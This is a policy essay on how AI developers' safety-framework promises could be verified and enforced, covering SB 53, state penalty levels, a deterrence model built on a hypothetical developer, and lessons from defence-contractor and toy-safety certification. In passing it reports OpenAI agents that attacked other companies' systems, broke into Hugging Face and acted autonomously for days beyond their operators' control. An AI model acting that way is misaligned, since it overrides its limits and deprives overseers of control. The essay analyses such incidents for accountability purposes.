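The same omission would be harder to challenge under the newer document. Its second cyber tier closely matches the old definition of High, but OpenAI attached no specific safeguard to it. The company promises appropriate mitigations and says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels. A regulator could still argue that leaving out misalignment safeguards was inappropriate, but it could no longer cite a line in a table requiring them.

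### What California did about the accusation

The California attorney general's office told Nolan in February that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, including its new AI laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Attorney General Rob Bonta's November lawsuit against OpenAI concerns agents that attacked other companies' systems, and its caption does not cite SB 53.

It is therefore unclear whether the office ever opened a file on GPT-5.3-Codex and, if so, whether it has closed it. No court is known to have ruled on the disputed clause. If the office decided privately that OpenAI's reading was reasonable, other developers have no official explanation to learn from.

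The argument resumed in July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*..., noted that the models had reportedly operated independently for days, which would seem to satisfy the autonomy condition. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, asked where the safeguards were now.

Critics also asked whether the models had reached Critical, the framework's highest rating. At that rating, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. A model can reach Critical by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended, critical systems. Johnston thought the models met this condition on a plain reading, but he conceded that the flaws used in the attack might not have been severe enough. OpenAI did not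 answer Nolan's specific questions about the rating.

By August, OpenAI had still not finished the clarification it had promised. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was preparing another version of the framework and had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error.

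### When the company changes its promise

A company can also make future breaches impossible to prove by removing the rule. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it dropped persuasion as a risk category and gave lower priority to safety drills. It disclosed both changes and gave reasons, such as a preference for continuous testing over drills. An outsider who found no persuasion tests for a model released in 2026 might have had a case under the earlier version but would have none under the revised one.

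Anthropic made a more consequential change in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the core commitment to pause development if the company could not meet its safety requirements. The original policy consisted of "if-then" commitments, under which the company would apply a given safeguard or pause if a model reached a certain capability. An investigator with records of a dangerous model, inadequate safeguards and continued training could have shown a breach of the old commitment, but the same records might not show a breach of the new policy.

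Gallagher quotes two explanations from inside Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting to those capabilities could force a ruinous slowdown while competitors kept building. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under that pressure. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said the company could not make commitments alone while its competitors were "blazing ahead".

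Karnofsky's explanation is a serious objection to strict rules. If crossing a threshold automatically stops a project, the people measuring the model have a strong reason to find that it has not crossed. The rule is easy to enforce once they report a crossing, but it makes an honest report less likely. Removing the automatic pause relieves that pressure, but it also removes the company's promise to stop. Another remedy would be to have someone with less at stake measure the model.

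The critics Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had argued in 2024 that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient", since investors would not tolerate commitments that cut into returns. Gallagher considers Anthropic's case the most important she describes because current law cannot address it.

She is largely right about SB 53. The act lets a large developer weaken its framework as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days, and no regulator has to accept the justification. This duty covers Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, not its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher describes the compliance document, which Anthropic published shortly before the act took effect, as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards for them. Even if the Responsible Scaling Policy had been Anthropic's legal framework, the company could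 probably have made the same change by publishing the new text and its reasons on time.

The 30-day period also makes a violation harder to prove. Suppose Larkmoor has promised to test the final version of every model. It releases an untested version on 11 April and publishes a weaker framework on 9 May, stating that it adopted the new text on 10 April. If that date is true, Larkmoor can argue that the weaker rule already applied. If staff wrote the change in May and backdated it, the release broke the old rule. Readers of the website can't tell which happened, but the document's edit history and the board's minutes could probably settle it.

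A company can also change what a rule requires by announcing a new interpretation, without changing the text. OpenAI presented its note about GPT-5.3-Codex as a clarification. If a court treated it as a material modification, OpenAI could say it had published the change and its reasons on the day of the release. But staff had used the model before then, and a new rule announced in February would not excuse a January breach of the old one.

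### Studies of whether companies keep their promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic attempt to measure how well AI companies keep their voluntary promises in general. It uses a detailed scoring guide to assess 16 companies' public disclosures against eight commitments that companies began making to the White House in 2023. The commitments include testing models before release and protecting model weights.

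OpenAI had the highest score, 83%, while the average was 53%. Companies did worst on securing model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on that commitment.

The study measured public disclosure, so a zero does not prove that a company leaves its weights unprotected. A company with excellent security that publishes nothing about it would score the same as one with no security. Secrecy is also more defensible for security than for most other commitments, since a detailed description might help a thief. A high score can also mislead, because a company can describe a procedure well and then not follow it. Wang and colleagues recommended that companies proactively disclose how they meet their commitments, in a form that others can verify.

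A regulator could use such scores to decide whom to question, but a low score would not prove a breach. To prove one, the regulator would have to show that the company had promised to disclose the information, or obtain the records and find that the company had not done the work.

The Midas Project's tracker, Watchtower, follows individual incidents and policy changes instead of scoring every company against the same list. This can produce more specific evidence. In February 2026, for example, Google updated the "Deep Think" mode of its Gemini 3 model. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test, whereas Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a "material increase in performance".

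According to Gallagher, Google first replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. It later said that further safety evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. The Midas Project inferred that people had been using the new model all along.

That is a reasonable suspicion, and the jump in the score looks material, but it does not prove that Google skipped an evaluation. Google says it ran additional evaluations, and only its records would show when and on which version. Also, the Midas Project is an advocacy group that looks for violations, so its list can't show how often companies keep their commitments.

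According to the second International AI Safety Report, which Gallagher cites, twelve frontier AI companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but as of early 2026 it was still uncertain how well the frameworks worked, and outside assessments of compliance were limited. Nobody can therefore reliably estimate how often developers break their frameworks.

### Writing a promise that can be enforced

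Much of the difficulty goes away if a company writes its promise more carefully. Larkmoor promised to "test every new model", which left it free to decide what counted as new. It could have written this instead:

*Before anyone outside the company can use a model, the chief safety officer signs a record confirming that the biology tests ran on the exact version being released. If anyone changes the model's weights after the tests, Larkmoor repeats them. It keeps the test logs and the signed record for five years.*

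The term "exact version" is easy to define because a computer can calculate a short fingerprint of the file that contains the weights. Changing even one number in the file almost certainly produces a different fingerprint. Larkmoor would record the fingerprint at the test and again at release, and an investigator would compare the two. However, even a small repair would then require a full round of tests. Larkmoor could exempt minor repairs, but it would have to define them in advance, perhaps by the amount of extra training, to prevent the old dispute from recurring.

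The promise also has a deadline, since the tests and the signature must come before release. A framework needs similar dates for its amendments. A company could promise that a weaker rule applies only to models whose testing starts after it has published the change. Larkmoor would then not benefit from rewriting its framework after a release.

Naming a decision-maker gives the investigator someone to question and makes it harder for a group to claim that everyone thought someone else had checked. OpenAI assigns the final decision on a release to its chief executive "or a person designated by them". This is good evidence of who made the decision only if the company records whom the chief executive designated for each release.

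The record-keeping rule, like the one for EU manufacturers' technical files, makes a missing record a breach in itself, even if somebody ran the tests. An investigator would not have to reconstruct what happened in April from people's memories.

The Codex dispute suggests another clause, for inconclusive tests. A developer could promise to treat a model as having a dangerous ability unless a named evaluation rules it out. OpenAI says it has sometimes done this "out of an abundance of caution", but it describes this as an example of past practice rather than a general rule. If the company had promised to do this for long-range autonomy, its admission that it lacked a robust evaluation would have done much to settle the argument.

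Clear drafting can protect the company too. If OpenAI had put the autonomy condition in the safeguards column in 2025, the Midas Project's accusation would have been much weaker. Even so, many developers will prefer vague promises, because SB 53 lets them choose their own standards and a precise promise is easier to break.

Lawmakers could require precise drafting without setting the safety thresholds themselves. Gallagher cites the policy analyst Dean Ball, who argues that AI is changing too quickly for policymakers to define the best standards. That is a good reason to let developers choose their tests, but not to let them leave "new model" undefined or throw away the logs. Developers could also share standard wording. METR (2025) has put in the public domain an example framework for a hypothetical developer, based mainly on the EU Code of Practice. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked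 California in August 2026 to add rules to SB 53, so the state may have an opportunity to require clearer definitions and better records.

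## Whether the penalties deter

Once a regulator has proved a breach, a court can fine the company. Whether the threat of a fine deters companies from cheating depends on what they gain by it. Larkmoor skipped its second round of biology tests to launch before a competitor. Suppose the early launch earned it an extra $10 million. A company that thinks only about money will compare that $10 million with the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it.

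### The deterrence condition

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard version of this reasoning in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Breaking a rule does not pay if the expected penalty exceeds the gain. For a breach of a safety framework, the condition is:

t × a × v × F > G

- t is the chance that a regulator opens an inquiry, given that the company has committed a breach.
- a is the chance that the regulator obtains the evidence, given that it has opened an inquiry.
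- v is the chance that the regulator proves the breach, given that it has the evidence.
- F is the penalty.
- G is what the company gains from the breach.

The formula assumes that some law covers the breach. If none does, F is zero and the rest doesn't matter.

Each chance has to be conditional on the step before it, or the product will be wrong. If a regulator obtains the logs in half of its inquiries and proves a breach in half of the cases where it has them, it wins a quarter of all its inquiries. Using that quarter as v and multiplying it by a again would count the missing logs twice and give a win rate of only one in eight.

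The three chances can also rise and fall together. An engineer who tells the attorney general about Larkmoor's two dates prompts the inquiry, identifies the logs to demand and helps explain them in court. A company whose few knowledgeable employees are all loyal probably knows that it is much less likely to be penalized than the average suggests.

### What the laws allow

Under California's SB 53, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, when a large frontier developer fails to publish a required document, makes a banned false statement, fails to report an incident or doesn't comply with its own framework. New York's RAISE Act, in *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*, penalises nearly the same violations but raises the maximum to $3 million for later ones. Illinois' SB 315, now the *Artificial Intelligence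 Safety Measures Act*, does the same and also penalises a developer that fails to commission the required audit.

California's older Unfair Competition Law (*California § 17206*) sets a much smaller penalty per violation but no overall limit.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Does it cover a breach of the company's own framework? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Yes, since January 2026 |
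| New York RAISE Act | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Yes, from January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Yes, from January 2028 |
| California Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 per violation | If the company misled the public or broke another law |
| FTC Act, Section 5 | Usually nothing for a first offence; over $50,000 per violation of an existing order | Only if the company misled consumers |
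| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Only if the company also broke a duty in the Act |

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois's law on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect in January 2027, but developers don't need a safety framework until January 2028. From the start, they must file a disclosure statement that identifies the company, its main owners and its contacts. A developer that files nothing risks a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for all of 2027.

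The FTC generally cannot fine a company the first time it deceives consumers, with exceptions such as when the company has broken a specific FTC rule. The agency obtains an order, and the company faces civil penalties if it breaks that order. The FTC used to ask courts to make first offenders give the money back, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021). The law firm Steptoe notes that the ruling rejected the agency's claim that section 13(b) of the FTC Act let it seek restitution or disgorgement. The FTC can still seek refunds through a slower process in some cases of dishonest conduct.

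State lawmakers considered larger fines. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection records that SB 53's maximum fell from $10 million to $1 million during the bill's passage. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that an amendment cut New York's maximums by 90%. The original bill would have let a court impose $10 million the first time and $30 million after that. A commentary in the New York Law Journal (2025) called the resulting stakes "modest" and said the governor had pressed hard for the reduction.

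### A $10 million head start

Suppose a regulator opens an inquiry into one breach in five (t = 0.2), obtains the evidence in half of its inquiries (a = 0.5) and proves half of the breaches for which it has evidence (v = 0.5). The product is 0.05, so 5% of breaches lead to a penalty. Nobody knows the real figures, but these may well be too high, given how few people could have reported Larkmoor.

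| Penalty | Amount | Expected cost at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| One violation of SB 53 | $1 million | $50,000 |
| A later violation in New York or Illinois | $3 million | $150,000 |
| A later violation under New York's original bill | $30 million | $1.5 million |
| 3% of $40 billion in turnover | $1.2 billion | $60 million |

Larkmoor gained $10 million and has a one-in-20 chance of having to pay a penalty, so the penalty would have to reach $200 million to cancel the gain. Of the penalties in this table, only the European fine would deter the company.

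Better enforcement alone can't make up for a fine as small as $1 million, which a developer with $40 billion in annual turnover takes in about every 13 minutes. Even if the regulator caught and penalised every breach, Larkmoor would pay $1 million and keep $9 million of its gain. If California had kept its original maximum of $10 million, penalising every breach at that level would at least have cancelled the gain.

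SB 53 sets its maximum per violation, so the total could be higher. Larkmoor's conduct might amount to two violations, one for skipping the test and one for the false sentence in its report. A prosecutor might find a third if the report lacks information the act requires. Even with three violations, the expected cost would be only $150,000. For the penalties to reach $200 million, a court would need to find 200 violations in California, or 68 in New York if every violation after the first counts as "subsequent". A developer's lawyers would argue that a violation is "subsequent" only if the company commits it after a court has penalised an earlier one.

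The European fine of 3% of turnover is also a maximum. The European Commission must show that the company broke the rules intentionally or negligently, and must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. But a fine far below 3% would still deter Larkmoor. For a company with $40 billion in turnover, a $200 million fine is 0.5%.

A fine capped at a percentage of turnover is less of a threat to a small developer. With a turnover of €600 million, the maximum fine is €18 million, and a 5% chance of paying it has an expected cost of €900,000. A small developer may also gain less from launching early, in which case a smaller fine is enough to deter it. But a start-up trying to catch up with its rivals could gain as much from an early launch as a much larger company.

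### How many violations is one false sentence?

At $2,500 per violation, a court would have to count 80,000 violations to reach $200 million. The Unfair Competition Law doesn't say what counts as one violation, so judges decide case by case, and how they count can affect the total penalty far more than the $2,500 figure does.

The most useful precedent concerns pelvic mesh, a surgical implant. According to Justia's summary of the appeal, *California v. Johnson & Johnson*, a trial court penalised Johnson & Johnson and its subsidiary Ethicon for misleading instructions and marketing that played down or left out the health risks. The court found 153,351 violations of the Unfair Competition Law and 121,844 of the False Advertising Law, and set the penalty at $1,250 each, a total of nearly $344 million. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17536* sets a separate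 maximum of $2,500 per violation of the False Advertising Law, and the state can collect under both laws for the same message.

In *People v. Johnson & Johnson*, the company objected, among other things, to counting each deceptive communication separately. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, argued in a supporting brief that courts should instead count the consumers a company advertised to. The California Court of Appeal kept the trial court's method but struck nearly $42 million in penalties for sales staff's conversations with doctors, because the state had no evidence of what the staff said.

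Larkmoor published a single report on its website. If a court counts communications, it might find one violation and impose a $2,500 penalty, which has an expected cost of $125. If 100,000 people read the report and the court counts readers, the maximum rises to $250 million. The Chamber's rule would have helped a company that contacted the same doctors repeatedly, but could be disastrous for one that publishes a single false statement to a large audience. The attorney general would still have to prove how many people read the report, presumably from Larkmoor's website records.

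A high number of violations doesn't guarantee a large penalty, because the judge also chooses the amount per violation. Severson & Werson's *People v. Ashford University, LLC* (2024), a law firm's summary of the case, describes a trial court's award of $22 million against a private university for more than a decade of misleading promotion, calculated at $9 per misleading sales call. At that rate, Larkmoor would have to commit more than 22 million violations for the penalty to cancel its gain.

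The same uncertainty applies to California's suit against OpenAI. According to International Business Times UK, the state is seeking $2,500 from each of the two defendants for each violation it proves. If the court counted one violation for each of the roughly 80 times that OpenAI reportedly lost control of its agents, the maximum would be about $400,000. If it counted each of the 17,000 actions in the Hugging Face attack, the maximum would be $85 million. The court might count violations another way, and OpenAI may win.

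### Court orders and surrendered profits

Besides imposing fines, a court can issue an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it. A judge could order Larkmoor to test the final version of every model and keep the logs. If the company intentionally disobeyed, the California Legislature's *2023 California Code, Business and Professions Code, Section 17207* (2023) would allow a penalty of up to $6,000 per violation, with each day of a continuing violation counted separately. One continuing violation would cost at most about $2.2 million a year, though a judge can also punish disobedience as contempt of court.

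A court-ordered delay would hurt more than a fine. If a model brings in $1 billion a year, an order that keeps it off the market for a month costs about $83 million. A 5% chance of such an order has an expected cost of about $4.2 million, more than 80 times that of one SB 53 fine. But Larkmoor may well have replaced the untested model before a court rules, and then the order could delay only its successors.

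A judge may also hesitate to stop a large developer's work because the state would bear some of the cost of a long shutdown. The Los Angeles Times cites an August report that California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. Budget projections suggest that this money helped turn the state's deficit into a surplus. An attorney general can still ask for a strict injunction, and Bonta has asked for injunctions against OpenAI.

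Courts can also order disgorgement, which makes a company give up the profits it earned from breaking the law. Steptoe notes that California's public prosecutors can now seek it. Disgorgement deters very little when most breaches go unpunished. Larkmoor would have a 5% chance of losing its $10 million, an expected loss of $500,000. As long as some breaches escape, disgorgement by itself leaves cheating profitable on average. It would reduce the fine needed to deter Larkmoor from $200 million to $190 million.

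Proving the gain is also difficult, because the state would have to separate what Larkmoor earned by launching early from what it would have earned anyway.

An FTC order mostly deters second offences. It can require outside assessments for 20 years, as the orders against Google and Facebook did, and these make later breaches easier to find and prove. Fines for those breaches can be very large. Facebook agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion over allegations that it had broken its 2012 order. Its share price rose when the press reported the settlement, partly because investors had been expecting a fine for months.

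### Investors who sue

Shareholders can sue a company that misled them, even though the New York and Illinois laws give private people no right to sue and only the attorney general can collect SB 53's penalties. Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026), in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*, argue that the new laws make such suits easier because developers must now file detailed safety reports, which a plaintiff can compare with what executives say on earnings calls or in marketing material.

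The main example is Cruise, a driverless-car company that General Motors owned. In October 2023 one of its cars struck a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise suggested publicly that the car had stopped on impact and didn't mention the dragging, but it had to tell regulators what had happened. The full account became public only after California suspended Cruise's permit. Investors sued, and in March 2025 a federal court allowed important parts of the case to proceed. The court compared Cruise's public statements with the regulatory record and found that the investors had plausibly alleged that the statements were false and that the company knew this or recklessly ignored it, as securities law requires.

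The court also let investors sue over the description of the cars as "Level 4", a term with a technical definition in an industry standard, but not over "fully driverless", which they would reasonably have understood to mean only that no safety driver sat in the car. Larkmoor's sentence about its framework is more like "Level 4", since a court can compare it with a published document.

The sums can be much larger than any state fine. If a $200 billion company's shares fall by 1% when the truth comes out, investors lose $2 billion. They usually recover only a small part of such losses in settlements, and insurers often pay much of that. Investors must also show that the false statement caused the loss. If Larkmoor's share price hardly moves when the skipped test becomes public, they have little to claim. Class actions are harder to bring against a company whose shares aren't publicly traded,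 because each investor may have to prove that she relied on the statement.

Pao and colleagues cite a count of 16 securities class actions related to AI in 2025, 7% more than in 2024 and 129% more than in 2023. That is a small number, and the figures don't show how many concerned safety. Their advice to companies would both help and hinder enforcement. They tell companies to document the factual basis for each claim before making it, which would give investigators the record they want. But they also recommend plain, nontechnical language in public statements because it is harder to test against a specific standard.

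### Why the fine may be the smallest cost

Many developers could reasonably reply that the statutory fine matters little compared with the other consequences of being caught. A hospital that learned about the skipped test might cancel its contract, engineers might leave, and lawmakers might impose stricter rules. Customers can act on a credible accusation without waiting for a court to rule.

Suppose a public inquiry costs Larkmoor $40 million in cancelled contracts, and a proven breach costs another $60 million in settlements with investors. The expected cost is 20% of $40 million plus 5% of $60 million, or $11 million. Even without a fine, that exceeds the $10 million gain. A $1 million fine adds only $50,000 to the expected cost. Larkmoor may have more to lose if it sold the model to a government, because false-claims laws can triple the damages, as the California Department of Justice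 notes of California's law.

Volkswagen's experience supports this argument. The diesel scandal cost the company more than €30 billion in fines, repairs, buybacks and settlements, and its shares lost about a third of their value in two days. But Volkswagen had already used the software for years, and the risk of such losses had not deterred the people responsible, presumably because they did not expect anyone to compare the cars' emissions on the road with those in the laboratory.

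Customers and investors can't punish a breach they never hear about, so Larkmoor faces none of these sanctions if a skipped test stays secret. Both groups may also care less than the argument assumes. Most customers have little direct interest in biology tests, and if every major developer has had a similar scandal, they have no better one to switch to.

Reputational damage can also hurt the developers that disclose the most, but a court can reduce a fine for a company that reported its own breach.

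### What happened when companies promised to regulate themselves

The formula leaves out other motives: executives may keep a promise because they believe in it, or because breaking it would embarrass them in front of their peers. Two studies of American industry tested how much a public commitment changes conduct by itself.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox examined Responsible Care, a programme started by the American chemical industry's main trade association. The association created it after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Members promised to follow principles and codes of practice on pollution and safety, but the programme had no explicit sanctions for members that ignored them.

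King and Lenox used data for 1987 to 1996 from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database in which factories report their emissions. They compared each factory's emissions with the level expected for its size and industry, and found that members of the programme did not improve faster than non-members. The programme had also attracted a disproportionate number of companies with poor records. King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

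Companies chose whether to join, so those with poor records may have joined because they were already in trouble. The factories reported their own emissions. Responsible Care may also have pushed non-members to improve, and that effect would not show up in a comparison with them. Even so, if membership had greatly changed how companies behaved, ten years of data should have shown some advantage for members.

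Jodi Short and Michael Toffel reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010). They studied industrial facilities subject to the federal Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. The EPA offered lower penalties to companies that found, reported and corrected their own violations. Short and Toffel treated participation as a commitment to self-policing and examined when facilities' compliance practices and results improved afterwards.

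Facilities were more likely to follow through on their commitments to self-regulate if regulators kept them and their competitors under heavy surveillance. Facilities with a history of poor compliance were much less likely to do so, although they had the most to improve. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace traditional enforcement.

Short and Toffel also found that facilities were more likely to keep commitments they had made without an explicit threat of sanctions. The simple deterrence formula doesn't predict this. They argue that threats can undermine a company's own sense that it ought to comply, so that it makes the commitment mainly to satisfy the regulator. The result may also have arisen because regulators threatened the facilities that were least likely to improve, although Short and Toffel tried to account for differences between facilities.

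For AI developers, these findings make frequent checks look more promising than larger fines alone. Checks raise the chance of catching a breach, and Short and Toffel's results suggest that they also help companies keep commitments they made sincerely. Clean Air Act inspectors could visit a factory and examine its equipment and emissions records. SB 53 provides no inspectors, so a Californian developer can publish a framework, break it and reasonably expect no official inspection.

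## Outside verification as a replacement for self-attestation

Lawmakers who don't want to hire inspectors could require AI developers to pay for outside assessments. The US Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War) planned to require such assessments of its contractors' cybersecurity, after years of accepting their self-attestations. In July 2026, it suspended the assessments, four months before they were due to begin on a large scale.

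### How defence contractors score themselves

Defence contractors keep drawings, test data and other sensitive but unclassified information on their own computers. Since the end of 2017, a standard contract clause has required them to protect it by meeting 110 security requirements from NIST, such as making staff log in with more than a password. At first, the Defense Department mostly relied on contractors' promises in their contracts.

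The department's Inspector General examined a small group of contractors and reported in 2019 that they did not consistently meet the requirements. Some did not enforce strong passwords or use a second login factor, and some had not fixed known weaknesses in their systems.

From November 2020, contractors generally had to file a score in a government database before they could win new work. A contractor starts with 110 points and subtracts one, three or five for each requirement it does not meet, depending on how much the gap endangers the information. The possible deductions total 313, so the lowest score is −203. A contractor that lacks the second login factor, worth five points, and misses two one-point requirements would file 103.

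The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) was meant to check such claims. SecurityWeek describes the third of CMMC's three levels as protection against the most advanced attackers.

| Level | What the contractor must meet | Who assesses it under the full scheme |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic safeguards for less sensitive contract information | The contractor, every year |
| 2 | The 110 NIST requirements | The contractor for some contracts, an accredited outside company for others |
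| 3 | The same 110 and 24 stricter ones | A government assessment centre, every three years |

CMMC also changed how contractors score themselves at Level 2. According to the accounting firm BDO's *CMMC Phase II Rollout Suspension* (2026), a contractor marks each requirement as met or not met, and the database calculates the score. The contractor can't submit a score below 88, or one with a three- or five-point requirement unmet. This gives prosecutors a precise statement to test against the facts. But a contractor whose true score is 80 can't qualify, so it has a strong reason to mark some unmet requirements as met.

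### A score of 104 that should have been −142

In January 2021 MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Massachusetts, filed a score of 104. In July 2022 a consultant it had hired told the company that its real score was −142, which meant it had lost 252 of a possible 313 points. MORSECORP left the 104 in the database until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it. In March 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million.

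The government used the False Claims Act, which penalises companies that make false claims for public money knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth. The consultant's finding made knowledge much easier to prove, because from July 2022 the company could hardly argue that it believed its score. An outside check can therefore help to prove a false attestation even when the company commissioned it for its own use.

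A whistleblower started the case. The act lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and file the complaint under seal, which gives the Justice Department time to investigate before the company hears about it. If the department takes over the case and recovers money, the whistleblower normally receives 15% to 25%. If the department declines and the whistleblower wins alone, the share is 25% to 30%. The MORSECORP whistleblower received $851,000, or about 18.5% of the settlement.

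Two former members of Georgia Tech's cybersecurity team prompted a similar case. The government alleged that the university had filed a score of 98 for an imaginary computing environment instead of the systems that held defence information. Its research corporation settled for $875,000 in 2025, and the two men shared about $200,000.

Neither case depended on a successful cyberattack, and nor did a much larger settlement in November 2026, in which ILC Dover and an affiliate agreed to pay $13 million over work for the Army, the Missile Defense Agency and NASA. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) says the government alleged inaccurate self-assessments, missing security plans and the use of a cloud provider without the required safeguards, but identified no specific breach. The alleged conduct ran from January 2018 to October 2024,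 so even a well-funded enforcement programme can take a long time to catch a false score.

A reward for reporting, which SB 53 doesn't offer, would give the Larkmoor engineer who knows about the skipped test more reason to come forward. Suppose Larkmoor had sold the model to a federal agency under a contract that required the company to follow its framework, and a court put the government's loss at $10 million. The False Claims Act triples damages, so Larkmoor would owe $30 million, and the engineer could receive $4.5 million to $7.5 million of it. That might make up for losing a career in a small industry. But the act covers only claims for government money. If Larkmoor had sold the model only to private customers, rewarding the engineer would require a new law.

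### The Pentagon's return to self-assessment

The Pentagon introduced CMMC in 2020, intending to require outside assessments across the defence industry. A revision in 2021 let many contractors assess themselves, and the detailed rules were not finished until 2025. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements* (2026), the final timetable had four phases. Self-assessments began on 10 November 2025, and outside assessments at Level 2 were to follow a year later.

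On 13 July 2026 the department suspended the second phase and all later phases. HSToday's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026) notes that the department had delayed the programme before, but had never paused a scheduled phase after the revised version entered contracts. The department argued that the cost of compliance was driving innovative companies out of defence work. It told its buyers to remove outside assessments from open solicitations and, at the next suitable opportunity, from existing contracts.

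The programme therefore remains in Phase 1, which relies on self-assessment. Contractors must still meet the same requirements, file scores and affirm them every year. Mondaq's *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026) argues that the suspension, if anything, increases the risk of fraud cases, because self-assessment is now the main way to enforce the rules. The department said it would continue some government-led assessments, but Mondaq's *DoW Review Pauses Parts Of The CMMC Program* (2026) explains that a separate memorandum ruled out new mandatory ones at Level 3.

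Contractors largely welcomed the pause. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that the department received more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments, and that over half supported the suspension. The respondents would have had to pay for the assessments, so their support is unsurprising. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, made the stronger criticism that an assessment describes a company's security at one point in time, while its systems and the threats to them keep changing.

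Outside verification can be expensive for small companies. At a congressional hearing on 18 November, Lyndon Lattie said his five-person company had received a quote of just under $200,000, or almost $40,000 per person, to prepare for a Level 2 assessment, pay the assessor and fix any problems. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports that he and other witnesses wanted the department to mark sensitive information more carefully, so that fewer companies and systems would fall under the expensive rules. Lattie did not ask the department to abandon its requirements.

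Some companies still want outside verification. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (2026) reports that 78% of respondents to a summer 2026 survey were continuing towards certification or already had it. Redspin, which ran the survey, sells these assessments, so this figure calls for some caution. More telling, only 23% of the large contractors surveyed were relaxing the requirement for their own subcontractors. A company that hands sensitive drawings to a supplier has its own reasons to want the supplier's security checked by someone else.

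The department has not said when outside assessments will return. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported on 27 October that the task force reviewing the programme had outlined several short- and medium-term steps. The pause was still in place when the November hearing took place.

### Outside laboratories for toys

The United States made a more lasting change for children's products. In 2007 manufacturers recalled millions of toys, many of them for lead paint. Congress responded the next year with the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act, which requires manufacturers and importers to have children's products tested by a laboratory that the Consumer Product Safety Commission has accepted. The company still signs the certificate, but must base it on the laboratory's results.

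A laboratory can check lead against a legal limit without seeing the company's emails or secrets. If a manufacturer switches to a new paint after the test and the change could affect compliance, the rules require it to have the toy or the changed part tested again before certifying it. Larkmoor's framework had no such rule for further training.

Cost was a problem here too, so Congress amended the law in 2011 to exempt some very small manufacturers from certain outside tests, while keeping the general requirement. The Pentagon could have similarly exempted its smallest contractors, although attackers may steal drawings from small suppliers too.

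### The privacy seal that attracted worse websites

An outside check is useful only if someone carries it out. TRUSTe, an American company, sold seals that websites displayed to show it had reviewed their privacy practices. It told the public it reviewed every certified company each year. The FTC alleged in 2014 that TRUSTe had skipped the annual review more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 and to stop misrepresenting its reviews.

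A visitor who trusted TRUSTe's seal was still relying on self-attestation, now by the certifier, because she could not tell whether TRUSTe had checked the website that year. The FTC used its authority over deceptive practices against TRUSTe, as it did against companies that falsely claimed to belong to data-transfer schemes.

In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, the economist Benjamin Edelman had already found that websites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. He used safety ratings from a company that tested sites for problems such as spam and unwanted software.

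Edelman attributed this to adverse selection. A seal is worth most to a website that visitors would otherwise distrust, so dubious sites have the strongest reason to buy one if the certifier sets a low standard. His study does not show that buying a seal made a site worse, and spam and unwanted software fall only partly within what a privacy seal covers. Still, he found no such problem with a competing seal from the Better Business Bureau, which was stricter about whom it admitted, so the certifier's standards seem to matter.

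Safety frameworks could have the same problem if compliance reviews remain voluntary and developers choose their own reviewers. A developer with a poor reputation would gain the most from a clean report and would look for the reviewer most likely to give one.

### The breast implants that passed inspection

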